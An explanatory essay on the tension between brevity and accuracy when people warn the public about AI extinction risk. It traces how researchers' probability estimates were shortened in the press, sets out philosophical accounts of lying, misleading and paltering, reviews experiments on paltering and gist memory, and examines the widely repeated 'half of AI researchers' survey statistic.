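# Honesty and Simplification in AI Risk Advocacy

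## Why people who warn about AI face a choice between being brief and being exact

AI risk advocacy means speaking in public to change what people or governments do about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Those dangers range from fraud and lost jobs to the possibility that future systems kill everyone on Earth. People who take the last possibility seriously usually treat it as a probability, with conditions attached and doubts about their own reasoning, but the public encounters it as a headline. Advocates therefore have to decide how much of their belief to leave out, and a warning that leaves out too much misleads people. Climate scientists were arguing about how much is too much long before AI researchers had an audience.

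### Who warns, and who listens

Scientists are the best-known advocates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gives warnings on television. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, warned Canada's House of Commons in March 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Campaign groups and AI company employees also give warnings. Nate Soares, president of one such group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

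The heads of AI companies now issue warnings themselves. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as saying of his industry's models that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for more caution about the pace of development.

All these people address voters, legislators and journalists, who give them little time. A voter may see only a headline on a phone. A legislator may sit through one briefing, such as the one Senator Bernie Sanders planned for his colleagues in September 2026 after proposing a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds even the most capable human minds). Journalists listen for longer but then have to compress what they hear. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) opens with three bullet points that cover the entire controversy.

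### One belief at two lengths

Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. He publicly backed Coxon, and his post is a useful example because it opens with a ten-word message: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) includes the rest of the post and his further remarks, which give a fuller account of his belief.

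The models that exist today pose little risk, but companies may build systems that improve themselves until they threaten humanity's existence. Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and it is not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger puts the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Financial Express pointed out in *'AI could kill all humans'* that this figure is his own and not an official estimate by his employer.

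The ten words leave out:

- the probability ("could" suits a chance of one in a million as well as one in two)
- the period of ten years
- the condition that far more capable systems have to come first, with alignment still unsolved when they do
- the low risk from present models
- the difference between what "we" believe, which is only that the thing could happen, and the number that Hubinger alone put on it
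- any account of how he reached the number, which the longer version lacks as well

Other people then shortened the message again. The headline over Maxwell's article has a "10% chance", without "more than" or "personally". Losing "more than" matters because Hubinger gave a minimum and no maximum, so someone who thought the chance was 40% could have written the same sentence. The Los Angeles Times summary attributed to "researchers", in the plural, a chance above 10% for "this decade". Coxon had written about the end of the decade and Hubinger about the next decade, so the summary seems to have combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, shortening ten years to about four. Scribner's opening line instead understated the estimate. It has researchers acknowledging a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity, which could mean a chance too small to worry about. These writers had little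 room for conditions, and there is no reason to suspect any of them of wanting to deceive.

### What the percentage is

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, which is the probability that a person privately gives to a claim. Someone has a 10% credence in a claim if they would be equally willing to bet on it or on drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. A person can have a credence about something that has never happened, such as human extinction, but the number alone doesn't show what it is based on. The same 10% could come from an insurer who has studied thousands of past insurance claims or from an AI researcher who has thought about the question for an afternoon.

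Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to such figures because laypeople and journalists who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Hinton partly agrees. He told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", and a month later he told the BBC that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". These remarks are compatible, since a guess can be the best estimate available. Replacing the number with "could" does not remove the guessing either, because each listener then supplies their own figure. Still, Gold is probably right about how people hear the number. Axios similarly observes that "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside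 a laboratory, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft.

A single probability also hides the reasoning behind it. Suppose extinction within ten years requires that superintelligence arrives, humans lose control of it, and everyone then dies. To use invented numbers, one researcher gives these steps probabilities of 60%, 30% and 60%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, and another gives them 20%, 90% and 60%. Both put the overall risk at about 11%, though they disagree about the first two steps.

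0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.108

Two advisers could both tell a journalist that the chance of losing control of advanced AI is "about 11%" for different reasons. One thinks that control will probably hold if the AI is built, and may want more money for alignment research. The other thinks that the AI probably won't be built but that building it would almost guarantee losing control, and may want a ban. A legislator who hears only the 11% can't tell these two views apart.

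Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, avoided the total. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that in that case "most people could die". He keeps the condition but doesn't say how likely it is to be met.

### How far informed people disagree

People in the field often state their probability of doom, or "p(doom)". Scribner notes that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* avoids that ambiguity by defining the event. In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people then alive die within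 five years. Soares, quoted in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, means the death of literally everyone.

| Who | Credence | In what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", no date | Scribner |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | "the most likely outcome" | everyone dies, no date | Scripps News |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2025) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
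| Elon Musk, head of xAI | about 20% | "doom", no date | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton (August 2026) | 10–20% | "doom", no date | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (September 2026) | above 10% | all humans die within ten years | Maxwell |
| Median panel expert, if AI progress is rapid (2026) | 10% | over a tenth of humanity dies, by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Median panel expert, if AI progress is slow (2026) | 2% | the same | Forecasting Research Institute |
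| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom", no date | Scribner |

Some of this spread would vanish if everyone answered the same question. Amodei's 25% includes many bad futures in which people survive, and the panel's figures are not for extinction, which the same experts would presumably consider less likely. But much of the disagreement is real. Assuming rapid progress, the median panel expert gave the defined catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050. Hubinger gives a far worse event at least twice that chance of happening in less than half the time.

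The table also omits people who decline to name a figure. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be provable or disprovable, and she does not think the predictions of doom are. Surveys of AI researchers supply more figures, but Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, refused to answer one. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he refused because many of its questions assumed the doomers' perspective. With opinion this divided, an advocate who says "experts believe" should at least indicate which experts.

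### Schneider's double ethical bind

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider (1945–2010) gave the best-known statement of the advocate's difficulty. He advised eight US administrations, and *Stephen Henry Schneider* (Santer and Ehrlich, 2024) describes him as a pre-eminent communicator of climate science to the public. In an interview published in *Discover* magazine in October 1989, he described two conflicting obligations.

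The climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists owe the public the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, he said, and that takes broad public support, which requires media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he went on, and make little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist has to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

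Critics quoted the passage for years without its last sentence. ClimateSight, a climate blog, compares the original with a version from a *Detroit News* editorial. The editorial omits the last sentence, the phrase "double ethical bind", the promise to tell the whole truth, and the wish to prevent a disaster. The cuts also leave "To do that" directly after "we are not just scientists but human beings as well", so "that" no longer refers to anything. In this version, the scientist seems to treat honesty as one option among others.

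In March 1996, the economist Julian Simon wrote in the newsletter of the American Physical Society that some environmental forecasts are "knowingly exaggerated or false" and used Schneider as his example (extract at DeSmog). He quoted Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Schneider (1996) replied in the same newsletter and reprinted the whole passage, with the invented sentence in brackets where it appeared in Simon's version. Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* also calls Simon's version a gross misquotation and says that the sentence was not in the *Discover* article. Simon had told the editor about the error after the issue was printed, but Schneider did not accept the corrected version either, because it still left out the context.

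The full passage does not satisfy everyone. The first commenter under Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) saw no substantial difference between the cut version and the original. A commenter at ClimateSight explained the worry better: people give weight to what scientists say because they assume the ethics of science govern it, not because they care about scientists' political goals. The objection has some force, because "we have to" can describe what broadcasters demand or recommend giving it to them, and the 1989 wording does not settle which. Schneider insisted he meant the first. In his reply, he said "being honest" meant covering all the caveats in depth and "being effective" meant presenting all the plausible threats, neither of which the media leave time for. On that reading, the bind is that the caveats and the threats are both true but compete for limited airtime.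 The original wording is looser, since a speaker could also capture the public's imagination with half-truths, and only the hope he expressed at the end rules that out.

Schneider offered methods for fulfilling this hope, and he complained that his critics left those out too. He recommended that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and that they write at several lengths, from editorials through articles to books, so that anyone who hears the short version can look up the caveats. He also urged scientists who offer probabilities to say which are objective, which are subjective, and on what basis. Hubinger's "I personally think" does part of this in three words, by marking his view as subjective. The longer works are less help when a voter reads only the short version or an opponent quotes only from it.

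### Two temptations

Advocates facing this choice may be tempted to overstate the danger to get attention, or to understate it to seem reasonable. Schneider's critics suspected him of overstating. AI advocates attract the same suspicion, and are also suspected of having a financial motive. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Cynics quoted by the Los Angeles Times think the biggest companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that would keep new competitors out.

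Coxon alleges the reverse. He says many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit to more fear in private, but this is one man's report of private conversations, and outsiders cannot check it. Hinton's statements are public, and *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, puts two of them side by side. In one, he says that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In the other, from April 2024, he says, "I actually think the risk is more than 50%". Only the smaller figure has a deadline, so the gap may be narrower than it looks. An adviser can also have good reason to give a government a number that allows for the views of less worried colleagues. But a minister who took the 10% as Hinton's own estimate would have badly misjudged how worried he was.

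## Lying, misleading, exaggerating and leaving things out

A minister who mistook Hinton's 10% figure for Hinton's own estimate might feel that Hinton had lied to him, and Hinton could deny it. They would be disagreeing partly about the facts and partly about the meaning of "lie", which people use for several different acts.

To tell these acts apart, take an invented advocate whose credence in extinction from AI is 10%. She has one minute with a reporter and is considering four messages:

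- "AI will kill us."
- "AI could kill us."
- "Leading scientists fear AI will kill us."
- Nothing about extinction, only fraud and lost jobs.

### Lying

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the four conditions of the traditional definition of lying. The liar makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, but on this definition the prisoner has still lied. Honest mistakes are not lies, so Roman Yampolskiy, who is almost certain of doom, could tell the reporter that AI will kill us and be wrong without lying.

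Other philosophers, including Thomas Carson, Jennifer Saul and Andreas Stokke, don't think lying requires an intention to deceive. They define a lie roughly as an insincere assertion, in which the speaker vouches for something she believes is false, whether or not she expects anyone to believe it. They rely on cases like Carson's, in which a student tells a dean that he didn't cheat. He knows that the dean knows he did, but the dean only punishes students who confess. The student isn't trying to convince anyone, yet it seems natural to say he is lying. Some defenders of the traditional view reply that he is being deceptive, and others that he isn't asserting anything.

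According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely accepted definition of lying is the traditional one, which requires an intent to deceive. *Lying by explaining* (Gaszczyk and Krogulska, 2024) says the rival view, which doesn't require that intent, now dominates. In its experiments, however, lay people were more likely to call a teacher's false explanation a lie when the teacher meant to deceive.

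The dispute hardly affects the advocate, because she wants the reporter to believe her. What counts as believing a statement false matters more. She thinks "AI will kill us" is probably false, not certainly false, so a strict reading of the traditional definition might not count it as a lie. Carson's definition includes statements that the speaker thinks are probably false. Seana Shiffrin goes further and says that people also lie when they flatly assert something while having no view on whether it is true. Carson's version at least seems right. Someone who tells you the last bus has gone, but privately thinks there is only a 10% chance that it has, has lied to you. If the advocate offers "AI will kill us" as a plain forecast, she is lying too.

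Her one possible defence is that she may think extinction is nearly certain if companies build superintelligence, but doubt that they will. In that case she could sincerely say "if they build it, it will kill us", and her short version leaves out only the condition. But the reporter has no way of knowing that she left it out.

### Exaggerating

To exaggerate is to present something as bigger, likelier or more certain than one believes it is. Some exaggerations are lies, such as telling the reporter that the chance of extinction is fifty-fifty. Hyperbole is different because the speaker expects listeners to recognise it. Saul's definition of lying excludes hyperbole, metaphor and irony, so a student who says "this exam will kill me" is not lying. The definition also requires the speaker to think she is in a "warranting context", one where she vouches for the truth of what she says.

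The exception for hyperbole doesn't easily cover "AI will kill us", because people like Soares say nearly the same thing and mean it. It might pass for hyperbole on a placard, but a reporter who hears it in an interview will reasonably take it as a forecast.

Figures of speech can also deceive. In an example from Saul, a gardener whose tomato crop has failed says, "We've got tomatoes coming out of our ears", to make his listener believe he has had a bumper crop. Saul says people would not typically call this a lie, because it is metaphorical, though some other philosophers disagree. Either way, a listener who believes him is misled about the crop. An advocate who calls AI "a ticking bomb" while thinking the risk is tiny deceives in the same way.

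### Misleading with true statements

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people convey more than they say. He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them, and he described cooperation with a set of maxims in four categories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists:

- **Quantity:** be as informative as required, and no more.
- **Quality:** try to say what is true, and don't say things without enough evidence.
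- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear.

In Grice's example, one person says she is low on petrol and another replies that there is a station around the corner. He hasn't said the station is open, but she will assume it is, because otherwise his reply would be irrelevant. This unstated message is an implicature, which is something a statement conveys beyond its literal meaning when the listener assumes the speaker is being cooperative. If he knows the station closed down last year, he has misled her even though his statement is true.

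"AI could kill us" literally means only that the chance isn't zero. But listeners also assume that the risk is big enough to be worth mentioning, and that the advocate would have said "will" if she believed it. Both assumptions are correct if she thinks the chance is 10%, so the message is vague but usually honest. The same words would normally mislead if she thought the chance was one in a billion.

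"It could happen" is less adequate if the reporter has just asked how likely extinction is, since it leaves out what he wanted to know. The maxims of Quantity and Quality conflict here, because "10%" is more informative but, as Hinton said of such figures, it is a guess. "My guess is one in ten" satisfies both maxims.

Many philosophers use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether by accident or on purpose, and "deceive" only for doing it on purpose. Deceiving also has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Paltering is deliberately misleading someone with true statements. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night.

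"Leading scientists fear AI will kill us" could be a palter. It is true, since Hinton is a leading scientist and fears it. But people can fear something they think has a 10% chance of happening, and the reporter may conclude that these scientists expect it. He may also conclude that most of their colleagues agree, when prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun do not. The advocate paltered if she chose her words to produce those beliefs, but if she didn't notice that they could, she misled him without deceiving him. An outsider who heard only the sentence couldn't tell whether she meant to mislead him.

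Spin is a looser term for choosing and wording true statements to favour one's own side. "A one-in-ten chance that everyone dies" sounds worse than "a 90% chance that humanity survives", though both give the same probability. An advocate who prefers the first wording because it is more alarming is spinning, even though her number is correct. Spin becomes paltering when the speaker wants her audience to believe something she knows is false.

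### Whether misleading is better than lying

Many people feel that misleading someone is less bad than lying to them, even when both are meant to create the same false belief. In a case from Saul's 2012 book on the subject, a dying woman asks a doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he was killed shortly afterwards. The doctor could lie by saying "He's fine", or mislead her by saying "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", which is true.

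The usual argument is that a misled listener shares the responsibility, because the speaker only said something true and the listener drew the false conclusion. The Prindle Institute, a university ethics centre, applied this argument to Supreme Court nominees whose careful answers left senators with false beliefs about what the nominees would do later. Its article calls such answers unethical but says the audience "also bears some responsibility" for being naive or failing to check.

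Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, replies that deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying to them, other things being equal. The speaker intends the same false belief in both cases. According to Times Higher Education's *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*, a review of her book, she thinks the idea of shared responsibility is one reason people wrongly believe that misleading is better. The petrol example supports her, because a driver who assumes the station is open hasn't been careless. Conversation would be impossible if people never made such assumptions. Saul's claim is about people who already feel a need to deceive, although her title sounds like advice to lie. Someone persuaded by her claim could also respond by giving up both lying and misleading.

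Saul does allow exceptions, such as courtroom testimony. It is a lawyer's job to notice an evasive answer and ask another question, so it is fairer to hold the questioner partly responsible for being misled. Senators at a confirmation hearing are in a similar position. Someone reading a headline about AI can't question the advocate, so the argument from shared responsibility is weak in the setting where an advocate might want to use it.

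Berstler offers another defence of the distinction between lying and misleading in *What's the Good of Language?*. Words have meanings, Berstler argues, only because speakers follow a convention of truthfulness. A liar breaks this convention, which is unfair to everyone who follows it, while a misleader keeps to it. *Better Lie*, a paper on the Diversity Reading List, argues that misleading is generally worse because it exploits more trust. The victim of a lie relies only on what the speaker asserted, while someone who is misled also relies on the speaker to be cooperative. Berstler may have found a real difference in fairness, but a reporter whom an advocate misleads with a true sentence still ends up with the same false belief as one she lies to, and may well print it.

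### How speakers and listeners judge a palter

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, tested how people react to paltering in negotiations. In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner bargaining with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth most to a commercial developer, so the sellers asked whether the buyer planned commercial development. Every buyer did. Some admitted it, some lied that their plans were residential, and some paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterwards the sellers learned the truth and rated the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

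| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Average price sellers would accept | Honesty rating once the truth was out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

The palter worked almost as well as the lie and caused almost as much resentment among the sellers. Their trust fell by 1.85 points on a seven-point scale after a palter and by 2.24 after a lie. Rogers and colleagues found no significant difference between the two and concluded that the damage was similar. But with only about 27 sellers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, and the liars did slightly worse on both measures.

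An online version with 155 people had similar results. Participants' trust in the buyer averaged 3.54 when he was honest, 2.54 when he paltered and 2.18 when he lied. A palter, once discovered, seems to lose the speaker most of the trust that a lie would.

Speakers, however, are more willing to palter than to lie. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. Half could tell the truth or lie, and the other half could tell the truth or palter by describing how well the car had started the week before. Although the researchers gave the lie a better chance of making the sale, only 55% of the first group lied, while 71% of the second group paltered.

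The researchers then randomly assigned 258 people to imagine either selling a car by paltering or buying a car and later finding out that the seller had paltered. The sellers rated their own ethics at 3.42 out of 7, and the buyers rated the sellers' ethics at 2.49.

In another experiment, 98 pairs bargained over land by online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while the sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8, a gap of 2.2 points. Paltering doesn't account for all of that gap, because buyers told to be honest also rated themselves higher (6.1) than the sellers did (4.6). That gap was 1.5 points, perhaps partly because a fifth of these buyers paltered anyway. Paltering therefore widened the gap by about 0.7 points, which was only marginally significant.

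Other researchers later accused Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On *Living #49*, a Many Co-Authors page about who collected this paper's data, three of her four co-authors say she helped only with a pilot survey of 184 executives, and the fourth doesn't know. The paper's claim that 52% of experienced negotiators palter in some or most negotiations comes from that survey, so it deserves less weight than the experiments.

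In all of these experiments, people were also haggling for their own gain. Listeners might be more forgiving of an advocate who misled them to protect them, or they might feel just as used.

### When silence deceives

The advocate's last option is to talk about fraud and lost jobs and leave out extinction. This isn't a lie on the traditional definition, because she has said nothing about extinction, but some AI safety campaigners use "lie" more broadly to include hiding what you believe.

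Withholding information doesn't always deceive either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates ignorance from error: not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. If the advocate gives a talk on voice-cloning scams, her audience won't learn what she thinks about extinction, but they won't have a false belief about her view. Some philosophers count leaving people ignorant as deception, but that would make almost every speaker a deceiver, since nobody can mention everything.

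Silence deceives when the audience reasonably expects that the speaker would have spoken up if there were something to tell, and so treats the silence as an answer. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror stayed silent and didn't raise his hand when questioned. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. Suppose a senator asks AI executives to raise a hand if they think their technology might kill everyone. An executive who thinks there is a 10% chance of this and keeps his hand down has told the senator something false.

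Direct questions create this expectation most clearly. Rogers and colleagues asked 255 people to imagine that they had used true statements to mislead a buyer about a car's engine. Those whose buyer had asked about the engine rated their own ethics at 2.74 out of 7, against 3.41 for those whose buyer hadn't. But both groups felt a strong obligation to say something about the engine (5.41 and 4.98 out of 7), so they evidently didn't think the lack of a question excused them.

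A speaker's role or topic can create the same expectation. If the reporter asks the advocate what worries her most and she talks about fraud, he will conclude that extinction worries her less. If she agrees to brief a legislator on "the gravest risks from AI" and covers only fraud and jobs, the legislator will draw the same conclusion without asking a question. She could leave extinction out of a newspaper column about fraud without misleading anyone.

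## Whether the overall message or each sentence must be true

Most short statements about extinction risk are slightly wrong. An advocate criticised for one may reply that her broad message was right even though one sentence wasn't. If every sentence was true, she may say that any false impression is the listener's own fault. The first defence judges her by her overall message, and the second by each sentence.

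A message has literal accuracy if every sentence in it is true as worded, and gist accuracy if the audience's overall understanding of it is true in the respects that matter to its decisions. Scribner's "non-zero chance" was literally accurate, but a reader who took it to mean a negligible risk got the gist wrong. "Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence" is literally false if one obscure engineer has worked out a method, but a voter who believes it wouldn't be badly misled if, as Hubinger says, even Anthropic has no plan yet. The ozone "hole", which was really a thinning, is an older example of a literally false description with an accurate gist.

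### What people remember of a warning

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory, which helps explain why people who know the facts often decide as if they didn't. In their account, someone who hears a message stores two memories of it at once. The verbatim trace, which fades quickly, holds the exact words and numbers, while the longer-lasting gist trace holds what the message meant to that person. Adults can use either, but they mostly rely on the simplest gist that lets them choose between options.

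In an example from Reyna's work on surgical consent, two patients hear that an operation carries a 2% risk of stroke. Later, one remembers the risk as 0% and the other as 10%. The first is numerically closer, but the second still understands that the operation could cause a stroke, which informed consent depends on.

Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from a choice that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. When experimenters describe the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 400 people die for certain or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies, most people gamble. Reyna and Brainerd argue that people reduce the first version to a choice between "some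 are saved" and "some are saved or none are", and the possibility that none are saved puts them off gambling. In the version about deaths, they argue, the possibility that none die attracts people to the gamble.

To test this, the researchers deleted the words about saving nobody. Readers could still work out the missing two-thirds chance, but the preference for the certain option largely disappeared. When the researchers kept those words and deleted the rest of the gamble, the preference grew stronger. One critic, David Mandel, argues that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", so ambiguity may explain part of the original effect.

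Reyna applied the theory to public information in *A Scientific Theory of Gist Communication and Misinformation Resistance* (*PNAS*, 2021). She argues that people often believe false rumours over scientific advice because the rumours offer a meaning, while the advice offers only facts. For example, some patients who know antibiotics don't work on viruses still want them, because they are ill now and think the pills might help. Repeating the fact doesn't address that reasoning. Reyna recommends explaining the gist, supporting it with facts and connecting it to the audience's values, while staying accurate.

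If she is right, an advocate can't rely on caveats that listeners will soon forget. One listener may remember "a 10% chance, though it's a guess" as "we're probably doomed", and another as "they're making it up". But the theory is about memory and choice, and a false sentence can still do harm, because a journalist can print it for readers who will take it exactly as worded.

### When people round off the truth

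People often say things that are false but have a true gist. In an example from the linguist Deirdre Wilson and the anthropologist Dan Sperber, Marie lives a block outside the Paris city limits and tells someone at a party abroad, "I live in Paris." Her listener will correctly conclude that she knows the city and spends most of her time there. In *Truthfulness and Relevance* (2002), Wilson and Sperber use such cases, which they call loose talk, to argue against Grice's maxim of Quality. They argue that listeners expect a remark to be relevant rather than literally true, and that a remark is relevant if it lets them draw enough useful conclusions to be worth the effort of understanding it.

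Jean-Baptiste van der Henst, Laure Carles and Sperber tested this in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling the Time* (2002) by asking strangers in the street for the time. Nearly everyone with an analogue watch rounded to a multiple of five minutes. They may have found that easier than reading the exact minute, but more than half of the people with digital watches also rounded, which took them extra effort. When the person asking wanted to set his watch, only about half of the strangers rounded. They also rounded less when he said he had an appointment in the next few minutes than when it was further off. People seem to adjust their precision to what the listener needs, without being asked.

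Advocates can't fully rely on this excuse. People know that "ten past three" may mean eight minutes past, and anyone who needs the exact minute can ask, but a television viewer who hears that half of AI researchers see a serious chance of extinction doesn't know what the speaker has rounded off and can't ask.

### A test based on decisions

These findings suggest counting a simplification as gist-accurate if a listener who later learned the full view would not change any decision the message was relevant to. Marie's "I live in Paris" passes this test at the party, but it would fail if she said it to someone registering voters for the city's elections.

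The test also works for probabilities. Suppose a government proposes a costly halt to the development of more powerful AI, and each voter would support it if the chance of extinction without it were above some threshold. The invented advocate's credence is 10%, but her message leaves the audience believing 50%. A voter with a threshold of 1% supports the halt at either figure, and a voter with a threshold of 80% opposes it at either. The message was not gist-accurate for voters with thresholds between 10% and 50%, who support the halt only because they misunderstood her and would withdraw their support if they learned her actual credence.

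The test only shows whether the advocate has conveyed what she believes, so she can pass it and still be wrong about AI.

### Who decides what the gist is

The advocate will usually apply the test herself, and she has reasons to be lenient. She knows all the caveats, so she can easily imagine that listeners hear them too, and she wants her short version to work. Rogers and colleagues found the same leniency about paltering, which sellers judged more kindly than buyers did. She would do better to show the message to a few dozen people who don't share her views and ask what it claims and what they would do about it. She could then give them the full version and count how many change their minds. An opponent should check the full version, since the advocate could slant that too. Nobody can test an answer improvised in an interview this way, but many advocates repeat the same few lines for years,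 and those can be tested.

Listeners also face different decisions. A broadcast may reach a man deciding whether to sign a petition and a couple deciding whether to have children. "AI could kill us all within ten years" may be enough for the man, but the couple would want a probability. An advocate speaking to a single legislator can be as precise as he needs for the bill he is considering. In a broadcast, she should think about which serious decisions people are likely to base on her words and be precise enough for those. Some listeners will still use her words in ways she couldn't foresee, and the test can't protect them.

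The most worrying objection is that "gist" can excuse anything. An advocate caught exaggerating can always say that her basic point stands, because "AI is dangerous" remains true even if her details are wrong. To prevent this, her gist should be specific enough that it could turn out to be false, and she should be able to write it down before anyone challenges her.

Even then, a lie can pass the test. A voter with a threshold of 1% would support the halt whether the advocate truthfully said 10% or lied and said 99%. The lie may change other decisions, such as how much hardship the voter would accept for the halt or whether she believes the advocate next time, but it would still be a lie if it changed none of them. Unlike rounding the time, a lie works only if the listener doesn't know about it. Gist accuracy can justify a simplification only if the advocate would be happy to explain it.

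### "Half of AI researchers"

A widely repeated statistic shows how hard these judgements can be. In 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a popular talk on the dangers of AI. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quotes Harris saying that "50 percent of AI researchers believe there's a 10 percent or greater chance" of humans going extinct "from our inability to control AI". A fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, found the same claim on Harris's website and a version of it in a *Time* article by Max Tegmark.

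The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In the summer of 2022, the project contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) responded.

The survey measured expectations of catastrophe in three ways. For one question, respondents considered the long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided their probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, and Grace reports in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that nearly half of respondents gave it 10% or more.

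The other two questions both asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but named different causes:

- "future AI advances" (149 answers, median 5%)
- "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" (162 answers, median 10%)

Harris used the question about control. A median of 10% means that at least half of the 162 people gave 10% or more, so he had a source for his number. But his sentence departs from the survey in several ways:

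- "AI researchers" were really 162 people from two conferences who chose to respond.
- "Go extinct" leaves out disempowerment, and no question was about extinction alone.
- "Believe" sounds firmer than the questionnaire, in which AI Impacts acknowledged "substantial uncertainties" and asked for "current best guesses".
- The other two questions, which Harris didn't mention, both had medians of 5%.

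The last of these is selective emphasis, not a literal error. It becomes an error when someone repeats the claim without the words "from our inability to control AI", because the median answer to the general question wasn't 10%.

The question about losing control also had a higher median than the general question, which is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The gap probably isn't just chance. Although respondents tend to choose round numbers, so that a few people choosing 10% instead of 5% can double a median, the same gap appeared in 2023 with a much larger sample. Naming a cause may have raised the estimates by making the catastrophe easier to imagine.

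The fact-check also contained a mistake. It objected that the question had a "response rate of four percent", and 162 is about 4% of the people invited. But Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the survey randomly gives each respondent only some of the questions, to cover more topics. Most people never saw this question. A reader of the fact-check would reasonably think that nearly everyone had refused to answer it, which is false.

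It also objected that on another question, twice as many respondents expected a good outcome as a bad one. That is compatible with Harris's claim, since a person can expect things to go well and still see a 10% chance of disaster. According to AI Impacts, 68% of participants in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

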